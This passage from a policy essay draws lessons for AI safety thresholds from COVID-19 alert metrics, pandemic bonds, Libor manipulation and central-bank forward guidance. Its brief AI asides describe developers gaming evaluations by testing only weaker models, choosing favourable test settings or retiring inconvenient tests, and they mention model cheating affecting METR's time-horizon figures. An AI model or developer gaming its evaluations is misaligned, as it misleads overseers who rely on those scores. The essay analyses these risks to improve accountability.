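By the time the court ruled, Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 (2021) noted, some regions had passed an incidence of 1,000 and politicians were still avoiding another national lockdown. An incidence of 100 now led to fewer hospital admissions than in April, because vaccination had greatly reduced the share of infected people who needed a hospital bed. Germany had therefore made weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 residents its main indicator that autumn, and in November federal and state leaders agreed on stricter rules at 3, 6 and 9.

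Germany had replaced a measure that had drifted with hospital admissions, which measured the danger more directly but became available later. Hospitals and health offices took time to report admissions, and the institute assigned each patient to the date the infection was recorded, so figures for past weeks kept rising. If a third of admissions were missing from the first published figure, a district with a true rate of 4 would appear to have a rate of 2.7 and stay under the first limit of 3.

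### A new map in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a similar change on 25 February 2022. Until then it had rated a county's transmission as high if the county had at least 100 new cases per 100,000 residents in a week, or if at least 10 per cent of tests were positive. The new "community levels" gave most of the weight to hospitals:

| New cases per 100,000 in a week | Medium level | High level |
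|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 10 weekly admissions per 100,000, or COVID-19 patients in 10% of beds | 20 weekly admissions per 100,000, or COVID-19 patients in 15% of beds |
| 200 or more | Automatic | 10 weekly admissions per 100,000, or COVID-19 patients in 10% of beds |

Under the new rule, a county with 150 cases, 5 admissions and 4 per cent of its beds in use for COVID-19 went from high to low without any change in its outbreak. The share of counties at the top level fell from nearly all to fewer than half. The CDC now recommended indoor masks for the general public only at the high level, so its advice to most Americans changed too.

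The CDC had a sound reason for the change, because vaccines, earlier infections and the milder Omicron variant had weakened the link between cases and severe illness. The old map no longer distinguished dangerous places from safe ones; it had saturated, as AI benchmarks do. But the timing made the change hard to trust. Many states were already lifting their mask rules, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the CDC was correcting the measure or going along with a decision politicians had already made.

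The new levels also gave later warnings, because people enter hospital some time after they catch the virus. The health-policy researchers Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski tested the levels against deaths three weeks later. With the statistician Laura Hatfield, they then argued that such risk metrics had not reliably predicted severe outcomes, and that the designers seldom stated how they weighed false alarms against failures to warn.

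### Austin's optimised thresholds

Austin, Texas, stated what its thresholds were for. In spring 2020, researchers at the University of Texas and elsewhere worked with local leaders to find the least restrictive rule that would keep the hospitals from overflowing. They chose daily hospital admissions as the indicator because case counts rose and fell with the supply of tests, and deaths came weeks too late to be useful. American dashboards did not usually show admissions, so the city had to collect and publish them itself.

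Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, simulated the epidemic in the metropolitan area, which had about 2.2 million people and 3,240 beds for COVID-19 patients. They began with two states, a lockdown that reduced transmission by 90 per cent and a relaxed period that reduced it by 40 per cent. They then used a computer to search for the hospital admission thresholds that required the fewest expected days of lockdown while keeping hospitals within capacity with high probability.

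The best rule started a lockdown when the seven-day average of admissions exceeded 80 a day, rising to 215 after September 2020. Ending it required admissions below the same threshold and COVID-19 patients in fewer than 60 per cent of the available beds. This second condition prevented the city from reopening while its hospitals were still rather full. The researchers compared the rule with two extremes:

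| Policy until September 2021 | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 | Within capacity |
| No further lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 | Demand 80% above capacity |
| Optimised trigger | 135 | 2,929 | Within capacity |

The trigger prevented the hospital crisis but hardly changed the number of deaths in the table, which excludes the extra deaths that overcrowded hospitals would have caused. Duque and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed it to minimise illness or death. A threshold is optimal only for its chosen goal, and a city that put more weight on preventing deaths would have needed a much lower one. A badly chosen threshold also does harm. A lockdown trigger of 50 admissions, which sounds prudent, would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

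The thresholds also depended on the optimistic assumption that the city could reduce transmission to vulnerable people by 95 per cent. With an 80 per cent reduction, the best thresholds fell to 30 and 110 admissions, lockdowns lasted 346 days on average, and expected deaths rose to 6,527.

The alert system that Austin adopted in May 2020 had more stages. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe four, from blue, with few restrictions, through yellow and orange to red, a stay-at-home order. They gave a day in blue a cost of 1, and multiplied the cost by ten at each step, so that a day in red cost 1,000. If c_t is the cost of day t, the computer looked for thresholds that

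minimise the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T,

subject to P(intensive-care patients never exceed 331) ≥ 0.95.

The figure of 331 was the hospitals' estimate of how many COVID-19 patients they could treat in intensive care. The team chose the thresholds using 300 simulated epidemics and tested them on 300 new ones. In an analysis starting in October 2020, yellow began above 10 admissions a day, orange above 20 and red above 120, again as seven-day averages. The city had to remain in each stage for at least two weeks. Orange covers a wide range because the team's method allowed up to ten days of orange to avoid one day of red.

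Yang and colleagues then tried other rules in the same simulated city:

| Rule | Indicator | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for total hospital beds | Hospital admissions | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | Share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
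| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | New cases | 42 | 0% |

The rule based on France's system did worse than the optimised four-stage rule because it waited for intensive-care beds to fill. By then many more patients were already on their way, so the city needed a longer lockdown and often ran out of beds anyway. The two-stage rule had only yellow and red, so the city had to use a lockdown where the intermediate orange stage would have been enough, and the median time in red rose from two weeks to more than nine. The comparison somewhat favours Austin's rule, because the team designed it for this simulated city, while the French and Harvard thresholds came from elsewhere.

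The actual winter was worse than the median forecast. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and recommended lower thresholds for orange and red. Austin was in red for 48 days, from 23 December to 9 February. The number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January.

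By late March 2021 the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The alert system may have contributed to the lower death rate, but cities differ in age, income and health, and the study did not isolate the system's effect. Intensive care stayed narrowly within capacity, which is better evidence for the method.

The city waited to announce the lower thresholds until admissions began to rise, because officials worried that a sudden change would undermine public trust. The change made the system stricter, and officials left time to prepare residents before it took effect. But until the announcement, residents could not have known which thresholds the city intended to use. If an AI company changed its thresholds in the same way, outsiders could not check whether it was keeping to them.

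### Updating thresholds as the disease changes

Austin updated its thresholds when its advisers judged it necessary. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield proposed making such updates routine. Under their method, a health agency chooses the outcome it wants to predict, such as a high death rate three weeks later, and decides how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed alarm. It then uses recent data to find the threshold that best fits that preference, and repeats the calculation as new data arrive.

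Suppose an agency wants a warning before weekly deaths exceed 1 per 100,000. If one reported case in 100 leads to a death, the threshold should be about 100 weekly cases per 100,000. If vaccination reduces that to one in 400, the threshold should rise to about 400. An agency that keeps it at 100 will raise more and more false alarms, until it suddenly abandons the measure, as New York did, or replaces it, as the CDC did.

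In the researchers' tests, thresholds that adapted in this way predicted deaths and intensive-care use better than fixed ones. Hospital admissions alone worked as well as combinations that also used cases and occupied beds. Using fewer measures is valuable because it leaves officials with fewer definitions to dispute and fewer delays to manage.

A moving threshold is harder for the public to follow, and the people who recalculate it may face pressure to choose a convenient value. An agency can limit that pressure by publishing the formula and the update dates in advance. This would also help address the German court's concerns that people must be able to foresee when a rule applies and that its assumptions must remain sound.

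### Infections and AI capabilities

The failures in these systems have close parallels in AI. In Kiryas Joel, tests of healthy people lowered the positivity rate while doctors reported that some sick people were avoiding tests. A developer could similarly let outsiders test only its weaker models and keep the strongest for internal use. New York had two positivity rates, much as METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated cheating. Better protection can also make a metric stop tracking harm, as vaccines did with case counts. If developers became much better at stopping models from helping attackers, a given capability score would correspond to less danger.

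The largest difference between infection rates and capability scores is that infection rates fall again. Germany could lift a curfew after five working days below 100. A lockdown itself helps to bring infections down, whereas securing a model's weights doesn't lower its benchmark score. The best score seldom falls except through revisions or measurement errors, so a safeguard that lasts until the score drops may be permanent. Lifting the restrictions therefore has to depend on something else, such as the quality of the safeguards or the developer's ability to monitor the model. An expiry date like Germany's could force a review, but if the restrictions lapsed without one, the model would still be as capable as when they began.

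Health agencies also had far more data. They could wait for three daily readings because new data arrived every day. A leading AI model may have no comparable successor for months, and testing the same model again does not remove an error that affects every test. Yang and colleagues could fit their simulation to more than seven months of local hospital data, then check it against what happened that winter. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a threshold. Adaptive thresholds might work for frequent harms, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks, if someone counted them consistently.

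Austin also knew roughly how many intensive-care patients its hospitals could treat, and could work backwards from that number to a threshold for admissions. No one knows which score on a capability index marks a comparable limit. Until someone does, Austin's intermediate stages are easier to copy than its optimisation. A developer can tighten security and testing in steps as scores rise, and reserve a halt for stronger evidence than a single score.

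## Pandemic bonds and Libor: contracts that depend on a published number

A mayor who regrets a threshold can announce a new one, as New York's did eleven days after closing the schools. The parties to a financial contract have much less freedom, because payments follow the exact wording and a court can enforce it. Finance therefore has long experience with truly automatic triggers. The World Bank's pandemic bonds relied on figures from an outside health agency and paid late or not at all. Libor, an interest rate on which contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended, failed because the banks that supplied the data had a stake in the result.

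### How the pandemic bonds worked

Outside help came too late in the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, which killed more than 11,000 people. The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to have money ready before the next epidemic. In June 2017, the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and transferred another $105 million of risk through swaps, which work like insurance policies (World Bank, 2017). Donor governments paid the premiums, which gave investors a high rate of interest. If an outbreak met the contracts' conditions, investors lost some or all of their principal and the Bank passed the money to the world's poorest countries.

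The conditions used case and death counts published by the World Health Organization (WHO), and AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, did the calculations. The WHO had some financial interest in the result, since it received part of the money that the facility paid out, but its counts leave less room for judgement than its declarations of emergency. However, PCS, an insurance data service, noticed that from 17 March 2020 the WHO's daily reports and its online portal gave different figures, so a contract that referred only to "the WHO figure" could have been read in two ways.

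The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, all of which had to be met at the same time. The dates below come partly from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the bonds kept by the trade publication Artemis.

| Condition | False alarm it prevents | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the Bank | A small outbreak | By late February 2020 |
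| More than 20% of cases confirmed | Suspected cases of something else | By late February |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | An outbreak confined to one country | About 27 February |
| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | A burst of unreliable early reports | 24 March |
| Cases growing exponentially across the borrowing countries | An outbreak that is already fading | 31 March |

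In its first calculation, on 9 April, AIR Worldwide found that the growth condition had not been met. Artemis understood that China counted as a borrowing country, so China's falling case numbers may have hidden growth elsewhere. The second report, dated 16 April, showed that growth had turned positive in the week beginning 31 March.

The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. It was all $150 million of the riskier Class B bonds and swaps, plus one sixth of the $275 million in Class A. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, and by 30 September they had received all of it. The poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. By 24 April they had 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries to Fight* (2020).

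### Why the bonds paid nothing for Ebola

The second Ebola outbreak of 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed almost 2,300 people before it ended in 2020. Class B covered Ebola and paid in stages, as Strohecker reported for Reuters in August 2019: $45 million at 250 deaths, another $45 million at 750, and the remaining $60 million at 2,500. Deaths passed 250 by December 2018. By the following August, more than 1,800 people had died in the Congo, enough for $90 million. But the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had recorded two, so the money was not paid.

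The economist Olga Jonas, who had worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, made the best-known case against the bonds. In *Pandemic bonds* (2019), she argued that the scheme had drained potential resources from the Congo, and that investment in ordinary public health would do more to reduce the threat. She told Bloomberg that the triggers "had to be late" and complex to make a payout less likely (*Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, Insurance Journal, 2020). The former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. The Bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies and did not need to pay investors to have money available.

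The Bank's Michael Bennett replied that the Bank had designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders. He also warned that a structure rewritten to fit the current outbreak might not cover the next one. The facility had a separate cash window that the steering body could use at its own discretion, and it gave $50 million to the response in the Congo in 2019. That July the World Bank (2019) announced up to $300 million more, mostly through its usual fund for poor countries. None of this money came from the bond investors.

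Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (*Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, 2025) largely agree with Bennett that critics should have attacked the decision to insure only multi-country epidemics, since the trigger followed from it. This is a fair defence of the contract, but a poor defence of how the Bank had sold it. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had said in 2017 that when Ebola struck, money would go out "with the first case". Its promotional video claimed that the facility could have saved thousands of lives in 2014. Anyone who believed these claims would have expected a payout long before the twentieth death in a second country.

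### What each added condition cost

When a trigger requires several conditions, it can fire only when the slowest one is met. If an outbreak meets them at times t₁ to tₙ and the calculation takes a further period c, the earliest payout comes at

max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) + c.

COVID-19 had met the conditions for deaths and spread to a second country by about 27 February, but the report confirming the payout came 49 days later. The 12-week rule caused 26 days of that delay, the wait for positive growth added 7, and the calculation took the last 16. AIR Worldwide needed a second week of data to judge growth in the first week, then took three days to report.

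Delay makes an epidemic response more expensive. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The facility had promised money "within days of an outbreak" in its brochure, but the 12-week rule and the growth calculation delayed payment for more than 14 weeks.

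Requiring all three conditions reduced false alarms but also made the bonds less likely to pay out in a real emergency. Suppose that 30 per cent of outbreaks that will soon fade reach the required number of deaths, that 30 per cent of those spread to a second country, and that half of those are still growing when AIR Worldwide checks. The chance of an unnecessary payout then falls from 30 per cent with the deaths condition alone to 4.5 per cent with all three. If the corresponding chances for a real emergency are 95, 80 and 80 per cent, the chance of a payout falls from 95 to about 61 per cent, so the bonds would not pay out in almost two emergencies in five.

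The growth condition adds a further risk because an outbreak's growth rate, unlike its death toll, can fall. An outbreak may grow quickly before it has killed enough people to meet the death threshold, then slow down by the time it has, so that it meets every condition at some point but never all at once. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the bonds could easily have paid nothing for COVID-19 if the WHO's case counts had followed a slightly different path.

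Jonas attributes the strictness to investors, but Meenan doubts that they asked for the growth condition, which made an unfamiliar product even harder to understand. Meenan thinks the Bank may have wanted lower premiums, or evidence that an outbreak was still getting worse when the money arrived. The designers worked in private, so outsiders cannot determine why the condition was included. If an AI safety commitment stated the purpose of each condition, people could at least check whether the condition served that purpose.

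Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the poorest countries received $195.84 million. The Center for Global Development observes that this payout does not show the insurance was a good buy, just as winning a lottery does not show that the ticket was. The Center also argued that the Bank could easily have borne the risk itself. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

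METR's template for smaller AI developers, by contrast, requires more testing when a developer crosses any one of its thresholds. A rule that required a high index score, a long time horizon and a measured acceleration together could not trigger until the slowest publisher had released its figure. Such a rule might suit a halt to development, but it would be a poor way to start a safety review.

A later fund hosted by the World Bank does not pay out automatically. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), a WHO declaration of an international emergency only requires the fund's staff to call a board meeting within three weeks, and the board then decides whether to release money. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in Central and East Africa on 17 May 2026, and the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) announced the board's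 approval 12 days later.

The board approved up to $220.6 million, slightly more than the bonds had paid for COVID-19. However, allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) shows that up to $175.7 million of this would come from existing projects, and countries still had to request it. The board acted quickly, but it could have refused, and countries could not have known in advance what they would receive.

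### How banks set Libor

The pandemic bonds depended on a second published number, six-month dollar Libor. Class A paid investors 6.5 percentage points above that rate, and Class B paid 11.1 points above it. Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another price or rate.

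Each working day, a panel of banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow in a given currency for a given period. A calculation agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest to produce Libor. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, ran the process. Banks could submit a rate without having borrowed anything that day, and after the 2008 financial crisis they made few unsecured loans to each other for three months or longer, so many submissions were estimates.

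Discarding extreme answers gave less protection than it seemed to. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06 and 3.07 per cent. The calculation averages the middle four, which gives 3.035. If the bank at 3.05 submits 2.95 instead, the calculation discards that answer but now includes the 3.01 it previously discarded, so the average falls to 3.025. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth $2.5 million.

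### What the settlements established

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million. Britain's Financial Services Authority found that the bank's derivatives traders had repeatedly asked the staff who submitted its Libor rates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, Barclays had also submitted low rates because high ones would have suggested that other banks thought Barclays was unsafe. UBS settled for about $1.5 billion that December, after investigators found that its traders had also recruited brokers and staff at other banks to help. Several other banks settled later.

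These settlements established that banks had tried to manipulate the rate over several years, but not how far the attempts had moved it on most days, which would have required knowing what honest banks would have submitted.

Courts later struggled to decide which submissions were false. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, because the trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, when that was a question for the jury to decide.

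An AI developer that reports its own scores can similarly pick whichever reasonable test settings suit it without falsifying anything. A rule against false reporting would not cover this, so the commitment has to specify the settings.

### Principles, transactions and fallbacks

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's financial market regulators, published 19 principles for benchmark administrators, the organisations that run benchmarks. The principles make the administrator responsible for every stage of the process, including any work it hires others to do. It must manage conflicts of interest, publish its method and consult users before making major changes. It must also prefer data from real transactions where they exist, keep records, submit to audits and plan for the benchmark's possible end. Banks and others that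 submit data must follow a code of conduct.

The principles were not law, but Britain had separately begun regulating Libor that April and made it a crime to deliberately mislead the public about the rate. In 2014 a subsidiary of the exchange company ICE replaced the bankers' association as Libor's administrator.

Regulators then moved the market to rates based on actual transactions. Since 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published SOFR, the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. The bank ranks the day's loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total amount lent. These loans often total more than a trillion dollars a day, so a trader would have to borrow or lend a vast amount at a bad price to move the rate. But SOFR measures something different from Libor, because it leaves out most of the extra interest that banks pay when lenders worry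 about being repaid.

Ending Libor also exposed a serious weakness in older contracts, many of which covered only a brief interruption. Some required the parties to keep using the last published figure, which would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one for years. In 2020 the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, published a standard fallback that firms could add to existing contracts. It replaced Libor with compounded SOFR plus the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar Libor the gap was about 0.26 percentage points, so if SOFR compounded to 5 per cent, the contract would pay about 5.26 per cent.

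The fallback could also apply before Libor disappeared, if the British regulator announced that the rate no longer represented its market. Congress passed a law in 2022 to supply a replacement rate for American contracts without a workable fallback clause. The dollar Libor panel made its last submissions in June 2023.

### Which repairs AI publishers could adopt

Epoch AI or METR could adopt most of the IOSCO principles without anyone's permission. Both already publish much of their method and correct their errors openly. They could also announce revisions in advance, pay for an outside audit, and separate the staff who produce scores from those who raise money from developers. Madhav and colleagues conclude that the pandemic bonds fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. A publisher can improve all three by releasing its data and a program anyone can run to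 check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The nearest equivalent of a transaction-based rate is a score the publisher gets by testing the model that customers use. Publishers can already do this for released models without relying on the developer's figures. But the score is easier to distort than SOFR, because it depends on one model's behaviour in a few tests rather than on thousands of loans by competing firms.

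Publishers could also write fallbacks, but a fixed adjustment would rarely work. Two interest rates may differ by a fairly steady amount, but a model that gains 5 points on a nearly saturated test might gain 25 on a harder one. The publisher would need to run many models on both tests while the old one still worked, then publish a table converting old scores into new ones. It should also say in advance what would make it retire a test. OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified shows why the company bound by a commitment should not decide when to retire the test.

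Other repairs need a regulator. A publisher can ask for access to unreleased models and a complete list of them, but it cannot compel a developer to provide either or punish one that misleads it. The Libor investigators relied heavily on banks' internal messages, which an outsider who saw only the published rates could not have obtained. If a metric is discontinued, a legislature may also have to replace it in laws, and in agreements whose parties cannot settle on a substitute.

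A regulator may have to keep a metric in publication while users move to another. After the Libor manipulation scandal, many banks wanted to leave the panels because they had little to gain from submitting rates and a lot to lose if someone later accused them of manipulation. In July 2017, the British regulator announced that the banks would stay until the end of 2021 but that it would not compel them to continue after that. AI developers now give evaluators access voluntarily, and they may become just as reluctant once a score can delay a product.

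## The Evans rule and the Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold

In 2012 and 2013 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Bank of England each tied a promise about interest rates to the national unemployment rate. Official statisticians, not the central banks, calculated the unemployment rate. Unlike the pandemic bonds, these promises triggered nothing automatically when unemployment reached the threshold. Unemployment fell to both thresholds much sooner than the banks had forecast, and neither bank raised interest rates when it did.

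### Why a central bank makes promises about future rates

A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis the Fed cut its rate to between 0 and 0.25 per cent and the Bank of England to 0.5 per cent, which left little room for further cuts. But the interest on a long loan depends largely on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be during the loan. If they expect 0.25, 0.25, 1, 2 and 3 per cent over the next five years, a five-year loan costs the average of these, 1.3 per cent a year, ignoring any premium for risk. If the central bank convinces them that the first rise will come a year later, they expect 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 2 per cent, and the loan costs 0.75 per cent a year. Forward guidance is a public statement meant to change expectations in this way.

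Once the economy has recovered, the bank will have less reason to keep its promise. It may prefer to raise rates early to hold down inflation, and lenders who foresee this will ignore the promise.

The Fed first gave vague guidance on interest rates and then moved on to dates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, it announced in August 2011 that a rise was unlikely until at least mid-2013, then extended the date to late 2014 and again to mid-2015. A date is easy to understand, but people can't tell from it how the central bank would respond if the economy did better or worse than expected. An extension is also ambiguous, since the bank may have become more patient or only more pessimistic about the economy.

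### Evans's proposal and the Fed's three conditions

Charles Evans, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, wanted to replace the date with economic conditions. With unemployment at 9.1 per cent, Evans (2011) said in *The Fed's Dual Mandate Responsibilities* that the economy was not much different from one still in recession. He proposed keeping rates near zero until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, unless the inflation outlook reached 3 per cent first. In that case, according to the text ForexLive published, "we would begin to tighten".

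Evans included the inflation limit in case he had misread the economy. If unemployment was high because people lacked the right skills, for example, low rates would raise inflation and create few jobs. Beckner reported that Evans admitted he "could be wrong" and called his plan a middle ground between opposite policies. His colleagues were not persuaded at first, and *Managing monetary policy risks* (Evans, 2012) noted that he had been the only dissenter at the previous two meetings. ThinkAdvisor's *Evans* (2012) reported that by November 2012 he had moved his thresholds to 6.5 per cent for unemployment and 2.5 per cent for inflation.

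Two weeks later the Fed adopted those numbers. The Federal Reserve (2012) expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as three conditions all held:

- Unemployment remained above 6.5 per cent.
- The Fed projected inflation one to two years ahead at no more than 2.5 per cent, half a point above its goal.
- People's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable.

Appelbaum (2012) reports in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* that the Fed had never before published such a specific economic objective. The Fed reserved the right to consider other information, including additional measures of the labour market and financial developments. Jeffrey Lacker, the only member to vote against the decision, objected to this way of describing the conditions and to the Fed's bond purchases.

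Officials insisted that they would not have to act when the numbers were reached. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, called them "thresholds for possible action, not triggers". If unemployment fell to 6.4 per cent, the Fed could raise rates but would not be obliged to.

### Unemployment fell faster than the Fed expected

Unemployment was 7.7 per cent when the Fed announced the rule, and its forecasts implied a first interest rate rise in 2015. By December 2013 unemployment had already fallen to 6.7 per cent.

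Part of the fall came from people leaving the labour force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is looking for work. Suppose 640 of every 1,000 adults are in the labour force and 50 of them are looking for work, so the rate is 7.8 per cent (50 ÷ 640). If 8 job-seekers give up, the rate falls to 6.6 per cent (42 ÷ 632), although nobody has found a job. In 2013 the share of American adults in the labour force fell by about 0.8 percentage points, as in this example, while the share with a job hardly changed. Many of those who left were retiring, and economists disagreed about how many of the others would return if jobs became easier to find.

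An unemployment rate of 6.5 per cent therefore meant a weaker recovery than the Fed had expected when it chose the number. In December 2013 the Fed said it would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below that threshold. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 per cent, it dropped the number and said it would consider a wide range of information. Narayana Kocherlakota of the Minneapolis Fed voted against the change, partly because he thought the vaguer wording created uncertainty. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent in April, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent.

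The Fed had promised only that it would not raise rates before the threshold was reached, and it kept that promise. But the threshold turned out to be a poor guide to when the Fed would raise them.

### How the Bank of England chose its number

The Bank of England studied the Fed's rule before adopting its own in August 2013. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) distinguished thresholds from triggers, as Yellen had, and added a third kind of condition, the knockout, which cancels the promise before unemployment reaches the threshold. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee rejected triggers for every indicator because no single number could summarise the economy well enough to justify an automatic rise in interest rates. It accepted that a threshold might influence people less than a trigger, since a threshold leaves them uncertain about what the Bank will do.

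The committee compared possible indicators by how well each reflected the economy, how likely it was to mislead, how good the data were and how easily the public could understand it. The output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, was closest to what the committee cared about. But nobody can observe it, and weak productivity had made estimates especially uncertain.

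The public was familiar with growth in gross domestic product (GDP), but statisticians revised the figures too much for it to serve as a threshold. In the first estimates, annual growth had risen above 3 per cent four times since 1993, but revisions removed two of those occasions within six months. The latest data showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A promise tied to 3 per cent growth would have taken effect at the wrong time in every case.

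Unemployment was a much better measure. It came out every month, about six weeks after the period it covered, and revisions were small. Its 95 per cent margin of error was about 0.3 percentage points, so a published rate of 7.1 per cent was consistent with anything from 6.8 to 7.4. The committee also warned that people entering or leaving the labour force could make the rate misleading.

Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent. The Bank's staff estimated that it could fall to about 6.5 per cent before it began to push up wages and prices, though they were very unsure of that figure. The committee chose 7 per cent, between the two, so that it would reconsider before the economy reached that point. It would not raise its rate from 0.5 per cent before then unless one of three knockouts applied:

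| Knockout | Who judged it |
|---|---|
| Inflation 18 to 24 months ahead more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher | The Monetary Policy Committee, from its own forecast |
| Medium-term expectations of inflation no longer stable | The same committee, from outside surveys and market prices |
| Low rates a serious threat to the financial system that regulators could not contain | The Bank's separate Financial Policy Committee |

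The committee recognised a weakness in the first knockout. If the committee overestimated the economy's spare capacity, it would keep rates low for too long, but the same mistake would lower its inflation forecast, so the knockout might not apply when it was needed. Adding outside measures of inflation expectations gave some protection against this.

### A three-year forecast that lasted six months

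The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* gave unemployment an even chance of falling to 7 per cent by about the summer of 2016. Three months later, the Bank put the chance of this happening by the end of 2014 at two in five, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. Unemployment was 7.1 per cent in the three months to November 2013, and in February 2014 the Bank issued new guidance.

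Unemployment fell in Britain for a different reason than in the United States. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) attributed the fall to exceptional growth in employment, with almost half a million more people in work since August. The Bank had expected companies to meet rising demand partly by getting more output from their existing staff, but productivity had barely improved, so they hired instead. The unemployment figures were accurate, but the Bank had misjudged how quickly the rate would fall.

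The Bank still saw room for the economy to grow before rates had to rise. It estimated spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, about half of it in unemployment and most of the rest in people who wanted longer hours. It also lowered its estimate of the unemployment rate below which inflation would start to rise, from about 6.5 per cent to between 6 and 6.5. It now aimed to use up the spare capacity over two to three years. In effect, this brought back the output gap, which the Bank had rejected as a basis for guidance six months earlier because nobody could observe it. Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, reported that analysts found the revised policy confusing.

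The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) recorded that unemployment had fallen below 7 per cent in February, which formally ended the original promise. The Bank did not raise its rate above 0.5 per cent until August 2018, when unemployment was about 4 per cent.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for unemployment | 6.5% | 7% |
| Rate when the bank announced it | 7.7% | 7.8% |
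| When the bank expected to reach it | 2015 | About mid-2016 |
| When the bank replaced it | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| When unemployment passed it | April 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rise above the promised level | December 2015 | August 2018 |

Professional forecasters seem to have understood that the threshold was not a trigger. In a January 2014 Reuters poll, economists expected unemployment to reach 7 per cent about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast, but they expected the first rate rise only six months earlier.

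### Evidence on whether the thresholds worked

Forward guidance works only if it changes what people expect. *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function* (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013) studied the Fed's guidance using a regular survey of the large banks and brokers that trade with it. Before the Fed first gave a date in its guidance, in August 2011, the banks and brokers put the chance that the first interest rate rise would come in the second half of 2013 or later at 18 per cent. A month later they put it at 78 per cent.

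That may have been only because the Fed had convinced them the economy was weak. To find out, the survey asked how low unemployment would have to be before the Fed raised rates, for a given level of inflation. If the dealers had only become more pessimistic about the economy, their answers should have stayed the same. Instead, with inflation at 2 per cent, their answer fell from 7.5 per cent unemployment after the Fed gave its first date to about 6.5 per cent after it extended the date to mid-2015. The dealers had concluded that the Fed would be more patient. Share prices also rose on the announcement days, which fits this interpretation, though the Fed sometimes announced bond purchases at the same time.

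So before the Fed published the number, dealers already expected it to wait until unemployment fell to about 6.5 per cent before raising rates. Femia and colleagues found no further shift in December 2012 and suggest that the thresholds may have made existing expectations firmer by stating them openly. All three worked for the New York Fed when they wrote the paper, but the survey answers would be hard to explain if the guidance had had no effect.

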